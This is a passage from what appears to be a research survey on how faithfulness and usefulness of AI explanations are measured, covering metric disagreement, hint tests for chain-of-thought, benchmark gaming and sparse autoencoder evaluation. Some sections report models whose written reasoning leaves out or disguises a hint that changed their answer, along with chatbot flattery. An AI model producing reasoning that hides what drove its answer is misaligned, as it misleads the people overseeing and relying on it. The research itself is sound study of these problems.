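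A commenter replied that nobody can fully understand a system that has absorbed so much detail about the world. To be certain of even one answer, the commenter argued, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it. If Gao only wants more dependable answers than current methods give, the commenter sees little difference between Gao's approach and the pragmatic one. Nanda and colleagues also doubt that full understanding is near, partly because other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable a component, as backup heads did in GPT-2.

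Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) uses the history of Venetian glassmaking to answer the pragmatists. In Orgad and colleagues' summary, Bau argues that curiosity should drive research because nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected work may produce the most important discoveries and want part of the field to pursue it. But they think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, and suggest exploring for about two weeks before looking for a task that the findings help with.

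Early circuit research might not have passed that check. Orgad and colleagues place it low on both of their scales because it neither recommended a specific action nor tested one. But they also credit it with laying the groundwork for later circuit analysis.

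## Whether metrics disagree through error or because they measure different things

The four positions give different advice partly because they assume different causes for the disagreement between metrics. If the metrics are faulty measures of one thing, researchers should repair them until they agree. If each metric accurately measures something different, repairs will only make the disagreement clearer, and someone will have to choose among them. Shanklin and colleagues separated disagreements over the concept, its specification and the instrument, but their clearest examples used invented functions. Other researchers have run several metrics on the same real explanations, and their results give some idea of what causes disagreement in practice.

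### What each cause would look like

Random error shrinks as data accumulates. Suppose a metric labels each explanation faithful or unfaithful. If p is the share it labels faithful and n is the number of explanations, the typical error in that share from the luck of the sample is

typical error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a share of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 explanations and about half a point with 10,000. A ten-point difference between two metrics on 10,000 explanations is therefore too large to come from sampling error.

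If two metrics measure different things, collecting more data won't change how much they disagree. If one metric's target is a stricter version of the other's, the disagreements will also all go in the same direction. Suppose one museum gives free entry to anyone under 16 and another only to those under 12. They will always disagree about 13-year-olds, but no visitor will pay at the first and get into the second free. Without this kind of relationship, disagreements can be just as stable but go in both directions, as when some people rank higher by height than by weight and others rank lower.

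One-sided disagreement doesn't prove that two metrics measure different things, though, because one of them may be biased. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has this kind of error, and repeating the measurement won't remove it. Random mistakes can also look one-sided. If 97 of 100 explanations are faithful, a judge who mislabels one in ten at random will wrongly reject about ten and wrongly accept almost none. A researcher therefore has to look at the disputed cases, or check the metrics against known answers, before concluding that they measure different things.

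### Metrics for attributions

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three metrics on models that classify rows of a table. The prediction gap adds noise to the top-ranked features and records how far the output moves. Ablation disturbs the features in order of importance and tracks how quickly the model's performance falls. Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of one method's attributions with the shapes of other methods' attributions. The three metrics ranked the attribution methods quite differently, and Barr and colleagues concluded that there was little consensus about faithfulness.

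They also tested the metrics on a case with a known answer, taking correct attributions for a simple model and shuffling a growing fraction of them among the rows to make them worse. Only the ablation score worsened steadily as more were shuffled. Bottleneck distance hardly changed until half the attributions were in the wrong rows, and the prediction gap rose and fell.

The metrics seem to disagree for both reasons. Bottleneck distance measures how much an explanation resembles the others, not how faithful it is, and as Barr and colleagues point out, it will tend to pick a bad explanation if most of the candidates are bad. The prediction gap has a more sensible target, but its results depend heavily on its settings. On one dataset, three versions of the same attribution method each ranked first, depending on how many features the researchers perturbed. With one kind of noise, random numbers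 scored better than a real attribution.

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026), a much larger comparison, applied 13 attribution methods and 17 metrics to models that process documents such as forms and receipts. It found more agreement, reporting moderate to strong agreement among several of the faithfulness metrics. Sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and the area over the perturbation curve ranked the methods similarly, although Shanklin and colleagues place these metrics in three different families. So metrics with different targets don't have to disagree, because an attribution method can be so much better or worse than the others that several metrics give it the same rank.

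The agreement might also come from a shared fault. These metrics all replace parts of the document with the same stand-in values. So does Occlusion, the attribution method that did best on faithfulness, which covers stretches of the input and records how the output changes. If the stand-in values are misleading, they distort both the method's attributions and the metrics' scores. Saifullah and colleagues reduced this risk, much as Hase and colleagues did, by looking for the values that lowered the model's performance least.

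They also found two metrics that disagreed with the rest because each gave most explanations nearly the same score. Their version of monotonicity gives a score of 1 if the output changes in step with the ranking throughout, and 0 otherwise. A single small deviation produces a 0, so most explanations got one. Infidelity, in the version they used, gave nearly the same score to every method except two based on attention. A ranking built on such scores is mostly arbitrary, so its low correlation with other rankings is not evidence about what faithfulness means. Researchers who count disagreements between metrics should first remove those that barely distinguish between explanations.

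### The hint test

The source of a disagreement is easier to see with chains of thought, because anyone can read the disputed text. The most popular test of whether chains of thought are faithful is the hint test that Zaman and Srivastava criticised. It keeps only the cases in which a hint changes the model's answer to the hinted one, and checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

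The researcher changed only the hint, so the hint presumably caused the switch, and a chain of thought that omits it leaves out something that affected the answer. A few switches may be coincidences, since a small change in a prompt can alter a model's answer for no good reason, and the new answer may happen to match the hint.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as an acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases from 12 models. The first searches the text for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second, the pipeline, runs the same search and sends any chain without a match to three language models, which classify it by majority vote. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, classifies each case by whether the hint served as a *reason* for the answer.

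The pattern search rated 74.4% of the chains faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%. With this many cases, the margin of error is less than one point either way, so sampling error can't explain the differences.

The figure for the pattern search needs some caution because Young's breakdowns by model and by kind of hint conflict. Both cover the same cases, but the models' scores average about 74% and the scores for the five kinds of hint average about 82%. The figures for the pipeline and Sonnet don't have this problem, so the comparison between them is firmer.

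The table gives that comparison for each kind of hint. Flattery hints invite the model to agree with someone, such as a professor, and consistency hints suggest that the model gave the same answer earlier. Metadata hints put the answer in data attached to the question. The labels for the last two rows are Young's.

| Hint | Faithful, pipeline | Faithful, Sonnet | Faithful by the pipeline only | Faithful by Sonnet only |
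|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 cases | 2 cases |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |

Young tests whether the disagreements lean one way with a standard formula, in which b and c are the numbers in the last two columns:

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

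If neither direction were more likely, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty. For flattery it is (883 − 2)² / 885 = 877. For grader hints it is 12.7, which is also well above 3.84, even though the disagreements there are fairly balanced and the two rates differ by only 2.9 points. With thousands of cases, even a slight imbalance counts as significant, so the size of the imbalance is more informative than the test.

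The flattery result is strong, but the raw counts make it look stronger than it is. The pipeline rated only 56 of the 2,034 flattery chains unfaithful, so Sonnet could have accepted at most 56 chains that the pipeline rejected. Comparing Sonnet's ratings with chance is a better check. If Sonnet had rated 54% of chains faithful at random, it would have accepted about 30 of those 56. It accepted only 2, so it was not guessing. The pipeline also accepted almost every flattery chain that Sonnet accepted, as it should if Sonnet was applying a stricter version of the same standard.

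The same reasoning explains why Cohen's kappa is so low for flattery hints. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement, and here it is 0.06, which by convention counts as "slight". Two classifiers that accept 97% and 54% of the same chains can't score much higher than that. Even if Sonnet had accepted no chain that the pipeline rejected, kappa would have been only 0.064. The low value therefore reflects the difference in strictness between the two classifiers, with very little inconsistency beyond that.

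### Mention and dependence

Young attributes the gap to a difference in criteria: the pipeline checks whether a chain mentions the hint, while Sonnet checks whether the chain presents the answer as depending on it. In Young's example, a chain includes the professor's suggestion of B, an analysis of some chemical properties and a statement that this analysis also leads to B. The pattern search counts the chain as faithful because it mentions the hint, but Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because it presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer.

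"Dependence" here refers to whether the text *presents* the answer as depending on the hint. The model's behaviour suggests that the answer did depend on it, because the answer changed when the hint appeared. Unless that change was a coincidence, the chain in the example contains both the hint and a false denial of its influence. Young calls both readings defensible, and that seems right. Someone who wants to know whether the chain would alert a reader to the hint should accept it, but someone who wants the true reason for the answer should not.

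This account fits flattery hints very well and the others less well. A chain can't give the hint as its reason without referring to it somehow, so if the pipeline detected every reference, Sonnet should never classify a chain as faithful when the pipeline doesn't. Yet this happened in 722 of the 2,768 disagreements, about a quarter. In each, either the pipeline missed a reference to the hint or Sonnet counted one that wasn't there. In Young's example, a chain picks the option "most consistent with the expected format". Sonnet classified this as an oblique reference to the metadata, and the pattern search found no keyword. It is hard to say which was right, but under a fixed definition of a reference, one of them was wrong.

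The pipeline can also make ordinary errors. Its three language models were given only the first 4,000 characters of each chain, so they would have missed a hint that came up later. Young had no human labels to measure such errors against. The evidence therefore suggests that the metrics disagree on flattery hints mainly because they measure different things, and on the other hints because of both this and error, in proportions nobody has measured.

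The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The two rankings correlate at 0.67, although with only 12 models the true figure could plausibly be from 0.16 to 0.90.

Some of this reshuffling may occur because each model's score covers only the hints that changed its answers. If those hints came mostly from professors, the model's score will fall far more under Sonnet's standard than if they came mostly from metadata, even if the two models write similar chains for any given hint. Weighting every model's results to the same mix of hints would remove this effect.

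### One model at 39%, 75% and 95%

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and others reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Readers have quoted such figures as facts about the model. On Young's data, Sonnet rates 74.8% of DeepSeek-R1's chains faithful and the pipeline rates 94.8%.

These figures aren't directly comparable. Young explains that Chen and others used a different prompt, model version and classifier. Young also describes the 39% in one place as covering hints in general and in another as covering only flattery hints, and the table shows how much that difference could matter.

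Young argues that the three figures don't conflict because they measure different things. That is convincing for 74.8% and 94.8%, which come from the same chains. It is less convincing for the 39%, because Chen and others also used a classifier built on a Claude Sonnet model. The two Sonnet-based results differ by 36 points, while Young's own two standards differ by only 20 for this model. The difference between mention and dependence is therefore unlikely to explain all of the larger gap. The model may also have behaved differently under the other prompt. Running each classifier on the other study's chains would show how much of the gap comes from the classifiers.

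### Reasoning that works without naming the hint

Both of Young's standards require a faithful chain to refer to the hint in some way. Zaman and Srivastava reject that requirement because many chains that failed the hint test passed the dots test or the unlearning test.

Suppose a model would normally answer A, and a professor's hint favours B. The hint causes the model to get a fact wrong, and the model reasons from that false fact to B in its chain, without mentioning the professor. If a researcher replaces the chain with dots and leaves the hint in place, the model goes back to A. The chain therefore produced the answer B even though it left out the hint. In a separate causal analysis, Zaman and Srivastava found that chains which never mention a hint can still carry part of its influence to the answer.

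The dots test and the unlearning test also measure different things. A chain passes the dots test if the model abandons the hinted answer when three dots replace the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava can apply the unlearning test only when the model gives the hinted answer even without reasoning. Since three dots are close to no reasoning, a chain that qualifies for the unlearning test will usually fail the dots test. Passing the dots test shows that the text affected the answer, and passing the unlearning test suggests that the answer draws on knowledge stated in the text. Gemma's chains did better on the dots test, while for Llama-3.2-3B at least half of the qualifying chains passed the unlearning test.

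That second result may be generous, because a chain passes if unlearning *any* one of its steps changes the answer. Suppose unlearning a step upsets the answer by accident one time in ten. A chain of seven steps would then pass with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

even if none of its steps mattered. The method tries to limit such side effects, but a rule that a single success is enough will always favour long chains.

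The hint test is subject to error too. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to label whether each chain mentioned the hint, and its labels matched their own 80% of the time.

Their experiment with repeated attempts shows how a change that looks like extra data can change the target. If a single attempt mentions the hint with probability q, and q is the same for every question, then

probability of at least one mention in k attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

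With q = 0.13 and k = 16, this gives 0.89, about the figure Gemma reached for the professor's hint. That result is therefore compatible with a model that leaves out the hint in 87% of its chains. Allowing more attempts tests whether the model can mention the hint at all, rather than how often it does.

### Different tests compared with different scorings

If metrics disagree because they measure different things, changing the test should matter more than changing how a score is calculated from its results. Two recent papers allow a rough comparison.

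Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, propose a test that removes some of the model's internal features. They run the model once to answer directly and once to answer after reasoning, and use a sparse autoencoder to list the features active at the answer in each run. They remove the features common to both runs from the direct run and measure how far the probability of that run's answer falls. A large fall means the answer relied on features the reasoning also activates, which they count as greater faithfulness. Using one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and one dataset of logic questions, they found that the test's correlation was about 0.10 with tests that alter the reasoning text, 0.25 with the unlearning test and 0.30 with a test that compares the network's internal circuits with the written reasoning.

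*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) alters chains of thought in four ways and scores each alteration with three metrics: the fall in the probability of the original answer, the fall in the logarithm of that probability, and whether the answer changed. For every kind of alteration, each pair of metrics has a correlation of at least 0.67.

So three ways of scoring one test agree much better than four kinds of test do. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the 0.67 is a correlation of values and the other figures are correlations of ranks. The lowest rank correlation in Resck and colleagues' table is 0.48.

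The high correlation between the two scores is also no evidence that either is valid, because in most cases both depend almost entirely on the final probability. The models were usually almost certain of their original answers, with a median probability of 1.00. If the probability starts at 1 and falls to z, the first score is 1 − z and the second is −log z. Both rise as z falls, so they rank the chains identically.

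The weak correlations between tests could come from noise instead of different targets. Psychologists have a formula for this, in which a metric's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one metric × reliability of the other)

Qianli Wang and colleagues changed the settings of the autoencoder for another model, Gemma-2-2B, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at above 0.8. If their test is equally reliable on Llama, and the unlearning test measures exactly the same thing, a correlation of 0.25 between the two tests would mean that the unlearning test has a reliability of only about 0.08 and is nearly pure noise. That seems unlikely but possible, and repeating the unlearning test on the same chains would settle it.

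There is a more specific reason to distrust these correlations. Some features are active for more than 90% of the questions in a dataset, and these probably reflect the multiple-choice format more than the reasoning. When Qianli Wang and colleagues left these features out, their score hardly changed for most of the models, but for Llama on the logic questions the average fell from 0.20 to 0.06. They used this combination to compare the new test with the others, though the test may be weakest there. The sign of the 0.30 correlation is also puzzling. A higher score on the circuit test means *less* faithful reasoning, so unless they reversed it first, a positive correlation means that reasoning that scores as more faithful on one test tends to score as less faithful on the other.

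A comparison within their own paper gives better evidence that metrics disagree because they measure different things. Besides the fall in probability, they measured how similar the active features were in the two runs. Both measures use the same autoencoder and the same runs, but similarity shows whether the features match, while the fall in probability shows whether they matter. Chains with above-average similarity were only 8% more likely than chains in general to have an above-average effect. Using the same autoencoder and runs should have made the measures more alike, so their weak relation probably has a lot to do with the difference in what they measure.

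Resck and colleagues' results also depend on how they alter the model's reasoning. They tested whether models rely more on their reasoning in languages with less training text. For maths and logic questions, they found no trend when they replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite. When they kept only the first third of the reasoning, models relied more on it in languages with *more* training text. One possible reason is that cutting a calculation short removes steps the model still needs, whereas the model can recover from a wrong word.

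Paraphrasing, one of the four alterations, shows how an error in an instrument can turn into a dispute about what its results mean. Lanham and others introduced it in 2023 to check for meaning hidden in the exact wording of a chain. If a paraphrase that preserves the meaning changes the answer, the model relied on something other than the content, which counts against the chain's faithfulness. But Resck and colleagues found that their paraphrases changed the text a good deal and altered the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as the inserted mistakes did. They therefore treated paraphrasing as damage, so that a changed answer counts in favour of faithfulness because it shows that the model was using the chain. The same rate of changed answers can mean more or less faithfulness, depending on whether the paraphrases preserved the meaning.

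### When a new target changes the winner

The cleanest experiment on targets studies chatbot behaviour rather than explanations. *Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) compares two ways to detect bad behaviour in a chatbot's replies, such as flattery or invented shared memories. Half of the 720 replies came from prompts that encouraged the behaviour. A researcher can ask which replies came from those prompts (*exposure*) or which replies contain the behaviour (*manifestation*). The answers differ because only 61% of the replies to those prompts showed the behaviour.

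Shin scored two detectors, a small specialised model called the auditor and a large general one called the judge, against each target on the same replies. Each score is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen positive reply above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Form of the detectors' output | Exposure: auditor / judge | Manifestation: auditor / judge | Change in the gap |
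|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor graded, judge yes or no | **0.804** / 0.718 | 0.690 / **0.811** | 0.207 |
| Both graded | 0.804 / 0.834 | 0.690 / **0.958** | 0.237 |
| Both yes or no | 0.736 / 0.718 | 0.660 / **0.811** | 0.169 |

Bold marks a lead too large to be due to chance. In the top row, the auditor leads on one target and the judge on the other. The two comparisons use the same trained detectors, replies and judge verdicts, and differ only in the definition of a correct answer.

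In the other rows, where both detectors give the same form of output, the judge still does better on manifestation, but the two are about level on exposure. The reversal in the top row therefore depended on both the change of target and a handicap for the judge, which had to answer yes or no while the auditor could give a graded score. The last column shows that switching from exposure to manifestation moved the gap between the detectors by about 0.2 whatever the form of output.

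A change in the gap between two competitors is a more reliable sign that the target matters than a reversal of their ranks. A reversal is easy to notice and quote, but it depends on how close the two were to begin with and on details such as ties and rounding.

Shin cautions that a single language model supplied the labels for manifestation, so the large judge's lead may partly reflect agreement between two large models. The labels for exposure don't have this problem, since the researcher knows which prompt produced each reply.

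### Separating the judge from the question

In Young's comparison, the pipeline and Sonnet are different judges and also look for different things. To separate these two differences, a researcher could ask several judges whether each chain mentions the hint and whether it gives the hint as a reason. If the metrics disagree mainly because they measure different things, the judges should agree on each question, but each judge should often answer the two questions differently. If the judges disagree on the same question, at least some of them are making mistakes or interpreting the question in their own way.

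People would also have to label some of the chains, since language models can share biases. Labeling a few hundred of the 883 disputed flattery chains would be enough to show whether most of them mention the professor and then present the answer as worked out independently. Young agrees that human labels on a small sample would be valuable.

Such an experiment could show that a classifier is accurate about the written reasoning, but not whether that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. All three of Young's classifiers use only the written reasoning, so they cannot show whether a chain that credits the professor is accurate, or whether the chemistry in another chain contributed to the answer. To find out, researchers need tests that change the reasoning or the network, and those tests also disagree with one another.

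Even perfect agreement on both questions would not decide which one a faithfulness score should answer. A mention is enough for a safety team that wants to catch outside influence, because the team then knows where to look. A student who trusts the chemistry because the model claims to have used it needs the stricter standard. For flattery hints, the same chains would score 97% for the safety team and 54% for the student, and improving the classifiers would not make the two figures agree.

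## Whether better scores mean better explanations

Researchers can agree on what a metric measures and compute it without errors, yet still go wrong by trying to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Marilyn Strathern with the familiar, more general form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal.

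An explanation's score can rise while the explanation stays the same. Researchers can also improve one property of an explanation and mistake this for an improvement in another. A call centre that rewards short calls can have both problems. Staff may hang up halfway through and ring the customer back, which halves the average call length without changing the service. Or they may work faster, and the manager may conclude, without asking customers, that they are happier.

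### Higher scores for the same rationales

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised scores on ERASER's two deletion metrics without changing the model's predictions or its rationales for ordinary texts. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both require running the model on a fragment, either the rationale alone or the text without it. Fragments rarely look like whole documents, so a second network can learn to recognise them. The method has four steps:

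1. Take a trained model and an attribution method, and use the top 10% of words as the rationale.
2. Make three versions of each training text: the whole text, the rationale alone, and the text without the rationale.
3. Train a second network, the case detector, to recognise which version it has received and, for fragments, which label the model gave the whole text.
4. Combine the two networks in a wrapper. For a whole text, the wrapper returns the original model's output. For a rationale from a "positive" text, it reports 100% confidence in "positive", and for the rest of such a text it reports 0%.

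In their example, a model is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 40% confident with the rationale deleted, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper replaces the 40% with 0%, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7 without changing the rationale.

Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both metrics, then add the two scores. The model's confidence on the whole text cancels out:

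combined score = s(rationale alone) − s(text without the rationale)

A wrapper with a perfect detector would always reach the highest possible value, 1 − 0 = 1. The table gives scores without and with the wrapper. Integrated gradients is an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Source of rationale | Movies: comprehensiveness | Movies: combined | BoolQ: comprehensiveness | BoolQ: combined |
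|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.07 → 0.80 | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.04 → 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.18 → 0.74 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.04 → 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.37 → 0.82 | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.16 → 1.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.05 → 0.77 | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

With the wrapper, random words score better than any real method does without it. The wrapper also reverses the order of the three real methods on comprehensiveness for film reviews, moving attention from last to first. The figures for random words are identical on the two datasets, which looks like a copying error, but the other rows don't depend on them.

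Hase and colleagues' objection to deletion scores applies here too, because the wrapped model classifies whole reviews exactly as before whenever the detector recognises them. The objection holds even if, as one could argue, the wrapped model is a new model and the metrics correctly describe its reaction to fragments. Hase and colleagues also mentioned in 2021 that someone could game such scores.

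A benchmark's organisers could block this trick by supplying the model and letting competitors change only the attribution method. They can't do that when a developer submits a model and its explanations together, as with the two-part models that select words before classifying them. A developer might also produce the trick unintentionally, because a training objective that rewards comprehensiveness rewards any reaction to fragments that raises the score. Hsia and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

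Another possible remedy is ROAR, which removes the features that an attribution ranks highest from both the training and test data, then retrains and retests the model. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is not the one people wanted to explain, and that fixing one flaw in a metric is not a positive reason to trust it.

Hsia and colleagues' second experiment supports the objection about trust. It tests EVAL-X, a method other researchers proposed in 2021 to catch rationales that merely encode the answer. For example, a selector might pass on a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The classifier could then always recover the verdict, but the reader would learn nothing. EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on texts with random words hidden, then uses it to classify each text from the rationale alone. The evaluator should be unable to infer the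 verdict from a full stop, so its accuracy should drop sharply. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than 10% as detection.

To avoid detection, they took the model's verdict on a film review and selected the words in the review that were most typical of that verdict in the training data. The model's accuracy was 92.5%. The evaluator's was 77.6% with five selected words, which would be low enough to count as detection, but 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with a hundred. Any other model that gave the same verdict would have received the same rationale, however it reached that verdict. EVAL-X therefore gave high scores to rationales that contained no information about the model beyond its verdict, even though its evaluator had been trained on incomplete texts.

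Hsia and colleagues concluded that neither set of metrics was suitable as a benchmark, but they didn't give up on finding better ones. They pointed out that researchers proposed and criticised many formal definitions of privacy before settling on differential privacy. The wrapper shows that a researcher can't infer better explanations just from a higher score on either deletion metric, particularly if the model has changed too. It doesn't prove that every such score is wrong, and both metrics remain in use.

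### Heatmaps that move towards the tumour

The explanations do change in Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. The researchers trained a network to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour in 3,064 scans from 233 patients. For each scan, a method called Grad-CAM produces an attribution heatmap, which colours the parts of the image by how much they contributed to the network's output.

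The researchers compare ordinary training with a method called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency. Suppose someone flips a scan from left to right. The heatmap for the flipped scan should look like the original heatmap flipped in the same way. The method rewards the network when these two heatmaps resemble each other more than they resemble heatmaps for other scans:

training loss = classification loss + 0.25 × inconsistency between heatmaps

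Akter and colleagues used radiologists' outlines of the tumours, which played no part in training, to measure *localization*, or how well a heatmap matches the region that people consider relevant. They also ran three perturbation tests. The insertion test restores pixels from hottest to coldest and tracks the network's confidence. The deletion test alters pixels in the same order. Iterative removal of features, or IROF, removes whole regions instead of single pixels.

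| Measure | Better | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans whose hottest pixel is inside the tumour | High | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of total heat inside the tumour | High | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion | High | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | Low | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF | High | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localization clearly improved, but the new network scores better on insertion, the old one scores better on deletion, and the two tie on IROF. The insertion and deletion differences are smaller than the typical variation of about 0.07 between the five groups of patients used for testing, so they are weak evidence that either network's heatmaps are more faithful. Akter and colleagues conclude only that the three metrics don't show a consistent gain in faithfulness.

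The disagreement may not come from the heatmaps. Insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, so the difference between them is 0.37 for both networks. Both scores would rise if consistency training made the network more confident about incomplete images, even if its heatmaps ranked the pixels no better or worse than before.

A heatmap that covers more of the tumour could be less faithful. Earlier work found that a network can predict tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain someone chose for the scan. With ordinary training, the network classified about 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the hottest pixel was inside the tumour in only 7% of those scans. If the network was relying on the surrounding anatomy, an accurate heatmap should highlight that anatomy. Higher localization scores after retraining might mean that the network now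 relies more on the tumour, or that only its heatmaps have changed. We can't tell which from the localization scores, for the same reason that we can't establish faithfulness in text from overlap with human rationales.

Akter and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure consistency, the property that the training rewarded, and only show examples of it. They recommend measuring consistency, localization and faithfulness separately. Their evidence comes from one dataset, one kind of network and one random seed, so it can't support a general judgment of the training method. It does show that a reported gain in localization doesn't establish a gain in faithfulness.

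### Do reconstruction scores predict useful features?

An explanation may also become more accurate without becoming more useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* lists utility, or whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, separately from faithfulness and plausibility. Research on sparse autoencoders offers a good test of whether scores predict utility, because developers have spent years improving these tools on two measures: how accurately they reconstruct a network's activity and how few features they use at a time.

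A common reconstruction score compares the language model's error in predicting the next word under three conditions:

loss recovered = (error with reconstruction − error with zeros) / (original error − error with zeros)

Suppose the model's error is normally 2, rises to 10 when zeros replace the activity in one layer, and is 2.4 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces it instead. The score is (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.95, so the reconstruction avoids 95% of the error that the zeros add.

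A useless autoencoder could have both a perfect score on this measure and a perfect number of active features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical autoencoder with unlimited features that uses only one at a time. It could assign a separate feature to every possible state of the network, like a phrasebook with an entry for every possible sentence. Its reconstructions would be perfect, but nobody would learn from it how the states relate to each other.

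Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight metrics. The metrics covered reconstruction and tasks such as removing dangerous biology knowledge from a model, or changing the country it associates with a city without changing the associated language. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, reconstructed activity slightly worse than the leading designs but scored best on five of the eight metrics in the range of 40 to 200 active features.

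Larger autoencoders also reconstructed activity better, but most designs became worse at separating concepts as they grew. A developer who considered only reconstruction would have rejected the Matryoshka design. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that reconstruction is necessary but not enough, and that gains on the usual scores don't reliably improve practical performance.

### Testing the tests of usefulness

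The conclusion about Matryoshka autoencoders depends on whether the other metrics are any good. Chanin, one of SAEBench's contributors, later checked six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and recommended against using two of the five metrics that favoured Matryoshka autoencoders.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has confused two concepts, such as profession and gender. The test deletes the features most closely tied to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at identifying profession. Targeted probe perturbation deletes features tied to one class and checks whether classifiers for the other classes keep working.

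Chanin tested these metrics on artificial activity built from 16,384 known features. When spurious correlation removal deleted ten features, its scores correlated at 0.65 with how closely an autoencoder's features matched the true ones. When it deleted 50, the correlation was −0.31, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. SAEBench's main results use 20 deletions, between these two settings. Even with ten deletions, an autoencoder that Chanin built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real language model, scores on both metrics fell during training when 500 features were deleted, which would imply that training made the autoencoders worse.

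There was also a problem of precision. Chanin ran each metric five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of those scores, two single scores need to differ by about

smallest reliable difference = 3.93 × s

For targeted probe perturbation with 50 deletions, s is 0.021, so the difference has to reach about 0.083 to be distinguishable from noise. The average score is only 0.094, so almost any realistic improvement could be too small to detect.

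In a harder comparison, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. This helps explain why developers keep using reconstruction scores, which can detect a small change in design even if nobody knows whether the change helps.

Karvonen and colleagues' conclusion still has some support from the remaining metrics that favoured Matryoshka autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) provides more direct evidence. On the paper's own artificial data, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variation in activity. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activity well even when most of its features are wrong.

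They also compared fully trained autoencoders on real networks with versions in which either the feature directions or the pattern of active features was restricted to random values. The trained and partly random versions scored 0.90 and 0.87 on interpretability, 0.72 and 0.69 on identifying concepts, and 0.72 and 0.73 on editing the model's behaviour. Full training added at most 0.03 to any score, which casts doubt on both the autoencoders and the broader set of metrics.

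Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, measured the connection between a score and a practical result more directly. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. For interpretability, a language model described each feature and predicted which texts would activate it. For utility, the researchers amplified features to steer the models' output, and another language model rated whether the result expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which, if there are no ties, is

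τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

The result was 0.298. Since (1 + 0.298) / 2 ≈ 0.65, the more interpretable of two autoencoders would also be the better one for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful if nothing better is available, but a developer could spend a lot of effort improving interpretability without improving steering. The relationship was strongest, at 0.54, for autoencoders with about 50 active features, and disappeared among those with many more.

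Xu Wang and colleagues also report that the correlation vanishes for the features best suited to steering. But their calculation compares interpretability with the percentage improvement from selecting better features, not with steering performance after selection. An autoencoder that already steers well has less room to improve in percentage terms, so this result doesn't show that interpretability stops mattering for the best features.

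### Predicting what a model will do

A natural test of whether an explanation is useful to people is whether it helps them predict the model's other outputs. To test the metrics directly, researchers would score a set of explanations for faithfulness, show them to people, and check whether the higher-scoring ones led to better predictions. Studies with people are expensive, so researchers often use language models in place of the people. Most of the recent evidence below is about which explanations help with prediction, so it bears on the metrics only indirectly.

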